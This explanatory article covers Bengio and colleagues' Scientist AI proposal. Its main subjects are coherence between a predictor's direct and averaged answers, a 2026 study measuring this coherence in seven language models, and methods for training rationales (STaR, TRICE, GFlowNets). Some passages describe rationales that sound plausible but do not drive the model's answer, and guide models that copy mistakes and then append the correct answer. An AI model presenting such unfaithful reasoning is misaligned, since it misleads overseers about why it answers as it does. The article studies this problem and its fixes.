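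C will work in about 63 of every 100 draws, so the averaged answer will be close to the exact average of 0.48. Each term is either 0.7 or 0.1, so the standard deviation of the terms is 0.6 × √(0.63 × 0.37), or about 0.29. The standard error of the average is 0.29/√K, which is about 0.03 for 100 samples and 0.09 for ten. Each sample takes three passes through the network, two for the latent statements and one for the query, so 100 samples need up to 300 times as much computation as the direct answer.

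With only two latent statements, the system could add up all four combinations instead of sampling. It could not do this with many statements, but 100 samples can still give a useful estimate, because the standard error of a sampled average depends on how much the terms vary and how many samples the system draws, not on the number of combinations.

The system can return the latent statements along with its predicted probability, as a trace of its reasoning. For compound C, the trace would give a probability of 0.63 that C lowers blood pressure, a probability of 0.26 that the pharmacologist was paid, and a chance of success of 0.7 if C works and 0.1 if it doesn't. A reader could then dispute a particular part. If she knows that the pharmacologist took no money, she can add this to the context, which raises the probability that C works to 0.75 and the averaged answer to 0.55. It is harder to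 establish whether the trace describes what the network actually computed, and doing so requires separate evidence.

The 2025 paper adds two requirements for such explanations. Users should be able to question any part of an explanation and receive a more detailed justification, as scientists do when they review each other's work. The explanations should also have "internal coherence", which the paper measures by the joint probability of their statements. For example, "the pharmacologist was not paid, and C works" has a joint probability of 210/380, or 0.55, while "the pharmacologist was paid, and C works" has 0.08. Adding a statement cannot raise a joint probability, so this measure alone would favour explanations with almost no content. The paper also calls for explanations to reduce uncertainty about the answer, which favours more informative ones.

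Ordinary program code called the Scaffold decides whether to release the answer. It withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. The Scaffold also has to handle cases where publishing a forecast changes the probability of the event. Suppose publishing a forecast of q attracts money for a better trial and raises the chance of success to 0.48 + 0.1q. A published forecast of 0.48 would then be too low. The consistent forecast is the value of q that equals 0.48 + 0.1q, which is about 0.53.

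### What a gap between the two answers reveals

The direct answer for compound C was 0.60 and the averaged answer was 0.48. Researchers often measure such gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a difference of a few percentage points matters more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. The log-odds of 0.60 are 0.41 and those of 0.48 are −0.08, so the gap is 0.49. With 100 samples, the difference of 0.12 in probability is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten samples, it would be little more than one standard error.

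The two answers should agree because of the law of total probability:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), summed over all values of z.

Every coherent set of probabilities obeys this law. If the gap is too large for sampling error, at least one of the Predictor's numbers must be wrong, whether the 0.60, the 0.63 for whether C works, or the 0.7 and 0.1 for the trial. If the 0.7 and 0.1 are right, a direct answer of 0.60 would require C to work with a probability of 0.83. A network might give too high a direct answer if its training data contained many reports of successful trials and few of failed ones, since the answer could reflect how often published trials succeed.

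Here, 0.48 is correct because it follows from the equations that define the example. A real system has no such equations, and the gap between the two answers does not by itself show which one to trust. The argument for trusting the average is that the intermediate questions may be easier than the original one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, with a proof sketch as the latent variable. Suppose the Predictor directly gives the conjecture a probability of 0.60. It then examines a three-step sketch and gives each step an independent 0.9 chance of being sound. The whole sketch is sound with probability 0.73, and if it is sound, the conjecture is true. Suppose the conjecture still has a probability of 0.5 if the sketch fails. The averaged answer is then 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.5, or about 0.86. This is an improvement if the Predictor is better at checking steps than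 at judging conjectures. If it tends to miss errors in proofs, the average will be overconfident.

Averaging helps only because the Predictor is imperfect. If it were perfectly coherent, its direct answer would already equal the average, whatever statements the Explainer proposed. The 2025 paper calls this kind of imperfection computational uncertainty, meaning error that more computation could remove without new data. A gap between the direct and averaged answers is evidence of computational uncertainty, since both rest on the same data and the same network. If someone is using the Predictor to block risky actions, it would be prudent to act on the more alarming answer until they find the reason for the gap.

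Finding no gap is weaker evidence, since coherent probabilities can still be wrong. Agreement between the two answers is informative only if the latent statements make a difference to the query, because irrelevant ones hide problems. If the Explainer had generated only "it rained in Montreal yesterday", the Predictor would have given 0.60 with or without rain, so the average would also have been 0.60.

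### How coherent are current language models?

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured this gap in seven current language models. None was trained in a way similar to the Scientist AI, so the study shows how large the gap is in ordinary models but not whether the Scientist AI's design would close it.

Potash asked the model each question in a separate call so that no answer could influence another. For compound C, this would take five calls: one for the probability that the trial succeeds, two for the probabilities that C works and that it doesn't, and two for the probability of success in each case. He then calculated the average exactly from the last four answers, which avoids sampling error. The residual is the direct answer minus the averaged answer, in log-odds, so the residual for compound C would be +0.49.

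The test items belong to four families. In the first, news sources make conflicting reports, and the model has to infer from their track records whether a particular source is careful or careless. One item asks whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85 per cent of the time and careless ones 55 per cent, and the Vigoum Gazette reports that the plant will stay open. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure, weighted by how likely each case is, is 0.307. In the second family, the model has to infer from an inspection log which of three faults a machine has.

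The third family uses HoVer, a dataset of claims that require several linked facts to verify. One claim might be that a publisher based in a certain building publishes the books of an author who writes about certain subjects. The latent variable is either whether the publisher publishes that author or whether one of the sources is careful. Potash used a language model to replace the real names with invented ones, so that the models under test could not answer from memory.

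The fourth family tests interventions. One item has a table of 500 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Technicians charged some slowly and others fast. Of the batteries charged slowly, 59.8 per cent kept most of their capacity, but this figure overstates how well slow charging works, because the technicians used it mostly on the better batteries from the newer line. If they had charged all 500 slowly, the proportion would have been 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781, or 52.6 per cent. Here 0.442 and 0.558 are the older and newer lines' shares of all the batteries, and 0.204 and 0.781 are the proportions of each line's slowly charged batteries that kept most of their capacity. The item checks whether a model's answer about charging every battery slowly matches the weighted average of its own answers about each line.

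Potash could calculate the correct answer to every item, so he could measure coherence and accuracy separately. The first three families also have a qualitative version, which replaces the numbers with words such as "usually". Agreement is easy when the latent variable makes little difference, as with rain in Montreal, so Potash left out such items. All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

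A residual can come from unstable answers or from judgments that contradict one another however the question is worded. If a model has residuals of +0.5, 0 and −0.5 when asked about compound C in three wordings, averaging over the wordings would remove the disagreement. A model with a residual of +0.5 in every wording would keep it after averaging. To tell these cases apart, Potash tested 60 of the items in three wordings each. He averaged each item's residual over the wordings, squared the average and took the mean over the items. He then subtracted a third of the variance between wordings, which is the noise that would remain in an average of three. The square root of the result is the persistent residual.

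| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Error of direct answer | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
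| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

Every column except the last is in log-odds and covers the first three families. The mean residual is an average of absolute values. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their averaged answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. Both models were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, even after correcting for the 21 pairwise comparisons. The order in the middle of the table is much less certain.

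Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but most of GLM's disappears when the wording changes, while much of Gemini's remains. A persistent residual is the worse problem for a system like the Scientist AI, because drawing more samples makes the averaged answer more precise without correcting the error. For example, if a Predictor always gives a probability of 0.80 that C works when the evidence supports only 0.63, the averaged answer will settle at an incorrect value of 0.58.

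A fixed correction would not help much either. Haiku's direct answers were on average 0.14 above its averaged ones and Gemini's were 0.11 below, but most of the persistent incoherence in both models varied from item to item. It also varied greatly by kind of item. On plant and machine items that stated every number, no model had a mean residual above 0.055. On the qualitative HoVer items, which combine vague descriptions with several linked claims, the mean residual was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

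The models answered the battery items correctly except for one answer each from DeepSeek and GLM, though there were only five such items. When asked about charging every battery slowly, DeepSeek ignored the intervention and gave 0.6735, exactly the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its own answers about the two production lines implied the correct figure, 0.605.

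### Which answer was closer to the truth?

Larger residuals tended to go with larger errors in all seven models. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 when both put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a residual of 0.1 or less, although GPT had only two residuals above 0.5 and Opus only four. Potash points out that part of the link is arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The residual is still useful as a warning because anyone can compute it without knowing the correct answer.

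When the residual was above 0.5, which of the two answers was more accurate depended on the model. Gemini's averaged answer was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for Haiku and 38 per cent for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's largest errors in these cases were in the probabilities of the latent variable, which would correspond to misjudging whether C works. Over all the items, the averaged answer was closer 39 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on the model, so averaging made the answer worse slightly more often than it improved it.

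This counts against assuming that explicit reasoning always improves a fast answer. It is weaker evidence against the Scientist AI, whose Explainer would learn to propose statements that help with a particular query, and whose Predictor would learn to make its probabilities consistent. In Potash's test, the item determined which latent variable was used, whether or not that variable helped. But the results suggest that an operator should measure whether the fast answer or the average is more accurate for a given Predictor and type of question, instead of trusting the average because it comes with reasons.

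More reasoning did not make models more coherent. GPT and Opus wrote the least before answering, 400 to 500 tokens, while Grok, GLM and Gemini wrote 9 to 18 times as much and had larger residuals. The models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same item within each model. Answers were neither more nor less coherent for wordings that led to longer reasoning, with correlations between −0.08 and +0.13, all compatible with zero.

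The 2025 Scientist AI paper cited OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 as a sign that generating explanations makes predictions more coherent. Potash's result doesn't directly contradict this, because all seven models did some reasoning and he didn't test them without it. But his result suggests that once a model does some reasoning, generating more text doesn't replace checking that its probabilities are consistent with each other.

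The study has clear limits. It is a preprint by a single author, and the mean residuals come from 90 items. The estimates of persistent incoherence are imprecise because they rest on 57 items. For example, Opus's value of 0.00 has a 95 per cent interval that reaches 0.14, so Opus could be less consistent than GPT. Reasoning effort also differed between models, with Grok at low, GLM and DeepSeek at high, and the others at medium. Language models wrote and checked the HoVer items, which might have introduced errors into the reference answers, though not into the measurements of coherence.

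### Earlier tests of consistency

Researchers were already using consistency to judge models when nobody knew the right answers. Potash builds on work by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, who use arbitrage to score language models' forecasts. Arbitrage is the guaranteed profit a trader could make from a forecaster's contradictory prices.

This works like the losing bets on a claim and its negation. At the Predictor's prices, a trader could pay $44 for a ticket worth $100 if C works and the trial succeeds, and $4 for a ticket worth $100 if C doesn't work and the trial succeeds. Because the Predictor's direct answer was 0.60, the trader could also charge $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the trial succeeds, and would keep $12 whatever happened. A score of this kind can combine many different logical relations between forecasts, and it works for real events that have not happened yet. Potash's invented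 items are less realistic, but he knew the correct answers, so he could check at once whether incoherent judgments were also inaccurate.

Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths (2024) had tested simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1. They found that language models break these rules in the same characteristic ways as people. One theory is that people make these errors because they estimate probabilities from small mental samples, which makes their judgments about related events slightly inconsistent. Zhu and Griffiths asked about events that the prompt stated directly, whereas Potash's models had to infer the latent variable from records. Potash also separated instability from contradiction, which the earlier study had pooled.

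His newer models passed the simplest checks almost perfectly, giving the possible values of a latent variable probabilities that typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. But they could still have a large residual on a HoVer item, so a test that only compares claims with their negations would miss most of the incoherence that matters for the Scientist AI.

### What has been built

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues specifies what the Predictor, the Explainer and the training objective must achieve, but reports no trained system or experiments. Its main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor whose use behind a safety check would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. The theorem does not show that the direct and averaged answers will agree, or that the trace explains either of them.

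Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Predictor from scratch on contextualised data. They also suggest a cheaper experiment, which is to train an existing language model further with the Scientist AI's objective. Any gains in safety or accuracy over the original model would be early evidence for the approach. Potash's residual would be a convenient measure for this experiment, as long as the experimenter also measured accuracy. Otherwise, a model could reduce its residual to zero by ignoring the latent variable and giving 0.60 for the trial whether or not C works. Its answers would then agree perfectly, but the reasons attached to them would be irrelevant.

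Bengio launched LawZero with about $30 million in funding. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he said at the time that the organisation would first demonstrate the method with open-source models, then use the demonstration to help persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the most advanced systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the mid-2026 paper, presents a mathematical framework, not a working model. No results from a trained Predictor appear to be public as of early October 2026, although LawZero may have prototypes it has not described.

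Some of the funding for the Scientist AI has arrived. TVN24's Polish news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's contribution at 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany's at 100 million euros. The total is several times the launch budget and should be enough to test whether a trained Predictor's two answers agree.

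## How does a network learn to propose good explanations?

The Scientist AI's Explainer has to learn which latent statements are relevant to a query. Researchers have worked for several years on the closely related problem of training a language model to write good rationales, which are chains of reasoning that accompany or precede an answer. Most training data contain questions and answers without rationales, so the model has to learn to write rationales from few or no examples.

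### Rationales as latent variables

Write x for a question, y for its answer and z for a rationale. A language model that writes a rationale before it answers gives y a total probability of

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over every possible z.

This is the averaging from the calculation for compound C, except that the latent variable is now a whole text instead of a true-or-false claim. Once we know the correct answer, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each rationale:

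p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) / p(y | x).

The denominator is the same for every rationale, so the product p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) can serve as a score. A rationale scores well if the model is likely to write it and then likely to give the correct answer.

Suppose a trial of another drug, compound D, has succeeded. The question describes the trial, and the answer is "it succeeded". Three of the model's rationales can lead to this answer. The others, with a combined probability of 0.35, always lead it to predict failure.

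| Rationale | Probability of writing it | Probability of "succeeded" after it | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D relaxes blood vessels | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The patients ate less salt | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| D makes the kidneys remove more water | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The scores add up to 0.40, which is p(y | x), and dividing each score by 0.40 gives the posteriors. Suppose we want to predict whether a second trial will succeed if every patient keeps to a fixed diet, and the three rationales give success probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. Weighting these by the posteriors gives 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.60. Keeping only the best-scoring rationale gives 0.9, which is far too confident, because the salt rationale is three-quarters as probable as the best one and implies that the second trial will probably fail.

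These probabilities, however, measure how often the model writes a given text. The posterior of 0.50 means that half of the model's rationales ending in "succeeded" would be the one about blood vessels. It is a sensible degree of belief in that explanation only if the model writes explanations about as often as they are true. The Scientist AI's design doesn't rely on this condition, because its Predictor evaluates whether each proposed statement is true.

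A real model can write far more than three rationales. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, too many to add up their scores. Scoring any one text is easy, but drawing texts from the posterior is hard because the right probability for the first word depends on all the ways the rest of the rationale could lead to the correct answer.

### The variational lower bound

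Let q(z) be the simpler distribution that variational inference moves towards the posterior. Multiply and divide each term of the sum by q(z):

p(y | x) = Σ q(z) × [p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) / q(z)].

The right-hand side is now an average over samples from q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log p(y | x) ≥ Σ q(z) × [log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z) − log q(z)].

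The right-hand side of this inequality is the variational lower bound. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior, which measures how different the two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. For compound D, log p(y | x) is log 0.40, or −0.92. If q equals the posterior, the bound is also −0.92. The bound falls to −1.07 if q gives each of the three rationales a probability of a third, and to −1.61 if q always produces the rationale about blood vessels.

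Training repeatedly draws rationales from q, then adjusts q and then the language model to raise the bound. Raising the bound by changing q shrinks the gap, so q approaches the posterior without anyone calculating it. If q is a network that takes the question as input, this is called amortised inference.

This method is hard to apply to rationales because they consist of separate words. One can't change a word slightly to see which way the bound moves, so each update has to compare the scores of whole texts, and these comparisons are noisy. Partly for this reason, *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) uses a method based on expectation-maximisation instead.

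### Keeping the rationales that reach the right answer

Expectation-maximisation alternates between drawing rationales from the posterior under the current model and adjusting the model to make those rationales more probable. Drawing them is simple if every rationale ends by stating an answer, since p(y | x, z) is then 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model can write rationales freely, and the programmer discards those that reach a wrong answer. The rest are samples from the posterior, although a hard question might need thousands of attempts to produce one.

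Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a training loop on this idea. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and a handful of worked examples that included rationales. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and writes a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. The program keeps the rationales that reach the correct answer.
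3. For the other questions, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries again. If the new rationale reaches that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint.
4. The program trains the original model on everything it kept, and the trained model starts the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent when given only worked examples and 60.0 per cent after training to answer directly. STaR raised this to 68.8 per cent without hints and 72.5 per cent with them, close to the 73.0 per cent scored by a model 30 times larger that answered directly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, STaR reached only 10.7 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for direct answers. The loop found usable rationales for just 28.7 per cent of the GSM8K training questions, and the model learns nothing from a question until the loop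 finds a usable rationale for it.

The filter checks only the answer, so it keeps bad rationales that reach the right answer by luck. A random guess is right one time in five on CommonsenseQA, and Zelikman and colleagues found that some of the kept rationales merely asserted that the answer had the property in the question. To reduce lucky answers, STaR has the model choose its most probable next word at each step. More varied sampling would cover the posterior better, but in their arithmetic experiments it produced more correct answers from wrong reasoning, and the reasoning eventually became meaningless.

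*EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as putting accuracy first, often making the model's probabilities much less well calibrated. One likely reason is that the model trains only on texts that end in a correct answer, so it gets no training in expressing doubt. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists many later variants of STaR, including V-STaR, which trains a separate verifier on both correct and incorrect solutions.

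Phan and colleagues identified another weakness in STaR. It approximately maximises the average probability of a correct answer, whereas likelihood training maximises the average logarithm of that probability. Compared with likelihood training, STaR therefore multiplies each question's influence by the model's current chance of answering it correctly. The multiplier is 0.9 for a question the model gets right 90 per cent of the time and 0.01 for one it gets right 1 per cent of the time, so the model may effectively stop learning to answer the harder question.

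Their own method, TRICE, stores one rationale for each question, initially written with the answer as a hint. In each round, the model writes new rationales for a batch of questions without hints. A new rationale that reaches the right answer replaces the stored one, and the model then trains on the correct stored rationales. A hard question therefore stays in training with its old rationale while the model keeps trying to find a new one. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, with a separate chain for each question. TRICE also makes failed attempts less probable, which reduces the noise in its updates as the model improves.

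Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, and trained a numerical prompt for it instead of changing its weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks. Rejection sampling draws several new rationales per question in each round, trains on the correct ones, and doesn't store any.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
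|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

TRICE clearly beat STaR on both GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. In Phan and colleagues' own GSM8K results, rejection sampling scored higher than TRICE, although they claim that TRICE outperforms it. STaR did worse than direct answers on BIG-Bench Hard, where each task had only about 150 training questions. Phan and colleagues think STaR memorised one set of rationales and kept reproducing them.

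### Sampling in proportion to a score

Emmanuel Bengio and co-authors introduced generative flow networks (GFlowNets) in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its score. For rationales, the pieces are tokens and the score is R(z) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), so a fully trained GFlowNet would sample from the posterior.

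The name comes from picturing probability as a fluid that flows from the empty text, through partial texts, to finished ones. With many kinds of object, such as molecules, different sequences of steps can lead to the same result, and the training loss has to take every route into account. Text written from left to right has only one route to each result, which simplifies the trajectory balance loss to

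L(z) = (log Z + log q(z | x) − log R(z))².

Here log q(z | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, including the symbol that ends the text, and Z is a number that the network learns for each question. If the loss is zero for every rationale, then q(z | x) = R(z)/Z. The probabilities must add up to 1, so Z must equal the sum of all the scores R(z). That sum is p(y | x), so the network has learned a value that is infeasible to calculate directly.

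Suppose Z is already 0.40 for compound D, but the network produces the three rationales with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For the blood vessel rationale, Z × q is 0.28 and the score is 0.20, so the loss is (log 1.4)², or 0.11. For the salt rationale, Z × q is 0.08 and the score is 0.15, so the loss is 0.40. The third rationale has a loss of 0.05. Training therefore makes the first rationale less probable and the other two more probable, until their probabilities reach 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125. Reinforcement learning that only maximises the expected score would instead move all the probability to the first.

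In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), Hu, Jain, Bengio and colleagues applied this approach to language models' reasoning. They used a variant called subtrajectory balance, which applies the same condition between every pair of points in a text and doesn't need Z. In a simple demonstration, they asked GPT-J for random whole numbers up to 100. The original model strongly favoured some numbers. After training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, it gave valid numbers but still favoured some over others, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

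Hu and colleagues then tried tasks with a real hidden step. One was to write the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story so that it fit the ending, which the model would normally not have reached yet. GPT-4 rated the GFlowNet's sentences 3.4 on average, compared with 2.7 after supervised training and 2.4 for prompting alone.

Another task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review was objective or subjective. The GFlowNet generated ten rationales for each sentence, and the model took a majority vote over the resulting answers. With 10 labelled examples, this method was 71.4 per cent accurate, against 64.3 per cent for supervised training on the labels alone. With 20 examples, the figures rose to 81.1 and 69.1 per cent. With 50, supervised training was slightly more accurate, at 89.7 per cent against 87.7. Learning to sample rationales seems to help most on this task when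 there are few labels.

The largest differences came in arithmetic. The model had to add and subtract several numbers using a calculator that could handle only two at a time, so it had to plan the intermediate steps. Training included 50 examples with the steps written out and 1,000 with only the answer. None of these examples involved five numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

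| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised training | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO found high-scoring texts, but many were not valid calculator instructions. The scores came from the original model, which couldn't reliably distinguish good working from bad. Matching the whole distribution limits the damage from a single badly scored text, but it does not correct the scores.

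Hu and colleagues note that the method also applies to sets of sentences, as long as a model can give the probability of the answer given the set. An Explainer would have to produce something like this, but they didn't test the method on such sets.

### Longer rationales

The texts in these experiments were short, but *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (Sun, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions about images with rationales of around 1,000 tokens. Subtrajectory balance needs a score at every token, which would take a lot of computation at this length. The paper's system, LaCoT, calculates the score at every eighth token and estimates the rest by linear interpolation. It also compares each new rationale with one written by a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, and ignores those that score too far below it.

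To answer a question, LaCoT samples several rationales, gets an answer from each, and chooses among the answers using an approximate average over the rationales. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks for versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that maximises reward.

| Method | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 38.2 | 50.0 |
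| GRPO | 62.6 | 36.8 | 47.9 |
| Supervised training | 62.7 | 38.7 | 50.6 |
| Supervised training with averaging | 64.4 | 38.9 | 51.6 |
| LaCoT with averaging | 68.4 | 43.3 | 54.9 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both methods average over rationales. They suggest that the GFlowNet training itself adds about 3 to 4 points, but the MathVerse figure is uncertain because Sun and colleagues report 39.7 elsewhere in the paper. On a fourth benchmark, MathVision, LaCoT scored 24.9 per cent, slightly below the original model's 25.4 per cent.

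*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied trajectory balance to mathematical reasoning of up to 8,000 tokens. Its score multiplies the original model's probability of writing a solution by a factor that is larger if the final answer is correct. Training was unstable because the log-probability of a long solution is a sum of thousands of terms, so *FlowRL* divided the log-probability by the solution's length. As a result, at zero loss, the factor that favours correct answers is raised to the power of the length, and the network no longer samples exactly in proportion to the score.

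FlowRL still scored higher on average than PPO and GRPO across six mathematics benchmarks. With the 32-billion-parameter model, it averaged 48.4 per cent, compared with 43.3 for PPO and 38.3 for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 35.6 per cent, compared with 32.0 for PPO and 32.5 for GRPO. But it scored lower than both methods on the AMC 2023 competition problems at both sizes, by about 9 to 10 points for the smaller model, and lower than PPO on AIME 2024 at the larger size.

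Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added a second criterion to the score. Their model solves visual puzzles in which the options are images. A rationale scores well if it makes the correct answer probable and also helps a small extra network predict an internal representation of the correct image. The finished system solved 73.8 per cent of the problems in their own benchmark, compared with 69.1 per cent for the best competing model trained on the same kind of data and 88.4 per cent for people. The 73.8 per cent figure reflects three stages of training, of which the GFlowNet is only the last.

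### Missed explanations and the cost of finding them

Suppose the network for compound D never writes the salt rationale. It writes the blood vessel rationale with probability 0.8 and the kidney rationale with probability 0.2, and it has learned Z = 0.25. Z × q is then 0.20 for the blood vessel rationale and 0.05 for the kidney rationale, which are exactly their scores. The trajectory balance loss is zero on everything the network writes, yet its answer about the second trial is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 instead of 0.60.

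Sampling in proportion to the score therefore depends on training with texts that cover all the good rationales. The variational bound has a similar weakness. Leaving out the salt rationale lowers it only from −0.92 to −1.39, and updates based on samples from q contain no information about the missing rationale if q never generates it. In fact, Zhu and colleagues prove that trajectory balance and the KL objective push the network in the same direction on average when the training texts come from the network itself. The practical advantage of GFlowNets is that they can also learn from texts from other sources.

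Hu and colleagues used this freedom to mix text from the unmodified network, a version that chose less probable words more often, and a store of earlier attempts. For arithmetic, they also put the 50 worked examples in the store. Both steps help the network find rationales that it might otherwise write only once in a million attempts.

Every attempt also needs a score. In *GFLOWPO*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a GFlowNet to propose instructions for another language model. Scoring each instruction meant running that model on a set of examples, so they stored the results for reuse in training. They also noted that a GFlowNet may still search only a fairly narrow region at a time, and shifted that region by showing the network a changing selection of earlier instructions. The resulting instructions averaged 78.7 per cent accuracy on six classification tasks, against 76.0 for the best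 competing method.

Variety among samples is weak evidence that a network hasn't missed any good explanations. GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's solutions as nearly twice as diverse as PPO's, but a network could write many different rationales about blood vessels and none about salt. We can check coverage for random numbers because we know the correct distribution, which we don't know for open-ended explanations.

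### Why a high score doesn't establish a cause

Suppose the model for compound D also writes "the manufacturer's share price jumped when the results came out" with probability 0.25, and then predicts success with probability 0.96. This rationale scores 0.24, more than any of the other three. But the share price rose because the trial succeeded, so buying shares would not have changed the trial's result.

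The score can't tell a cause from an effect, because it is a joint probability, which we can factor in either direction:

p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) = p(y | x) × p(z | x, y).

A rationale can also score well without affecting the model's own answer. If the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 from the question alone, any common phrase that leaves this probability unchanged can score highly. Comparing p(y | x, z) with the model's probability for the answer without a rationale would reveal this, but the posterior doesn't include that comparison.

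Phan and colleagues saw something similar when they tried an alternative to TRICE called reweighted wake-sleep. It trains a guide, a second model that is given the correct answer and proposes rationales leading to it. In some runs, the rationales shrank until they were empty. In others, the guide wrote almost what the ordinary model would have written without the answer, including its mistakes, and then added the correct answer at the end. In one run, the KL between the guide and the ordinary model was 0.61 for the reasoning and 42.5 for the final answer. Giving the guide the correct answer changed almost nothing but the last line, and the reasoning did not help produce that line.

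People's approval might not catch this. In a small study, crowdworkers tended to prefer STaR's rationales to human-written ones, but they were judging how well a rationale justified the answer, which is plausibility rather than faithfulness. A better test is to change the rationale and see whether the answer changes too. Li and colleagues intervened in this way on their model's predicted images, by adding noise and swapping internal states, and report that the answer probabilities changed. Their evidence covers only the images, so the written rationales need a separate test.

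## Where does the graph come from, and is it causal?

The rationale about the manufacturer's share price scored well because a joint probability doesn't show which event is the cause and which is the effect. The arrows in a causal graph point from cause to effect, so their usefulness depends on where they come from.

A person can draw the graph, an algorithm can learn it from data, or a programmer can ask a language model for it. For compound C, a person can draw the arrow from "C works" to the pharmacologist's assertion because they know that writing an article doesn't change a compound's chemistry. Drawing by hand works when somebody knows the subject, but nobody can do it for every question a general system might receive. Using data or a language model avoids that work, but data often don't determine an arrow's direction, and a language model's arrows may only repeat what people have written.

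### Why data may not settle the direction

Suppose half of the adults in a town sleep badly. Of those who do, 80 per cent have high blood pressure, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Let A stand for sleeping badly and B for high blood pressure, so that P(A) = 0.5, P(B | A) = 0.8 and P(B | not A) = 0.2. Out of 100 adults, 40 have both, 10 only sleep badly, 10 only have high blood pressure and 40 have neither.

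Half of the adults surveyed have high blood pressure, and 80 per cent of them sleep badly, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. These numbers fit both the graph A→B, in which bad sleep raises blood pressure, and the graph B→A, in which high blood pressure disturbs sleep. Surveying more people would make the proportions more precise but would not help us choose between the graphs.

The two graphs predict different effects from an intervention. For example, roadworks might keep the whole town awake. If A→B is right, 80 per cent of adults will then have high blood pressure, so P(B | do(A)) = 0.8. If B→A is right, the noise replaces the usual cause of bad sleep and does not affect blood pressure, so the figure stays at 50 per cent and P(B | do(A)) = 0.5.

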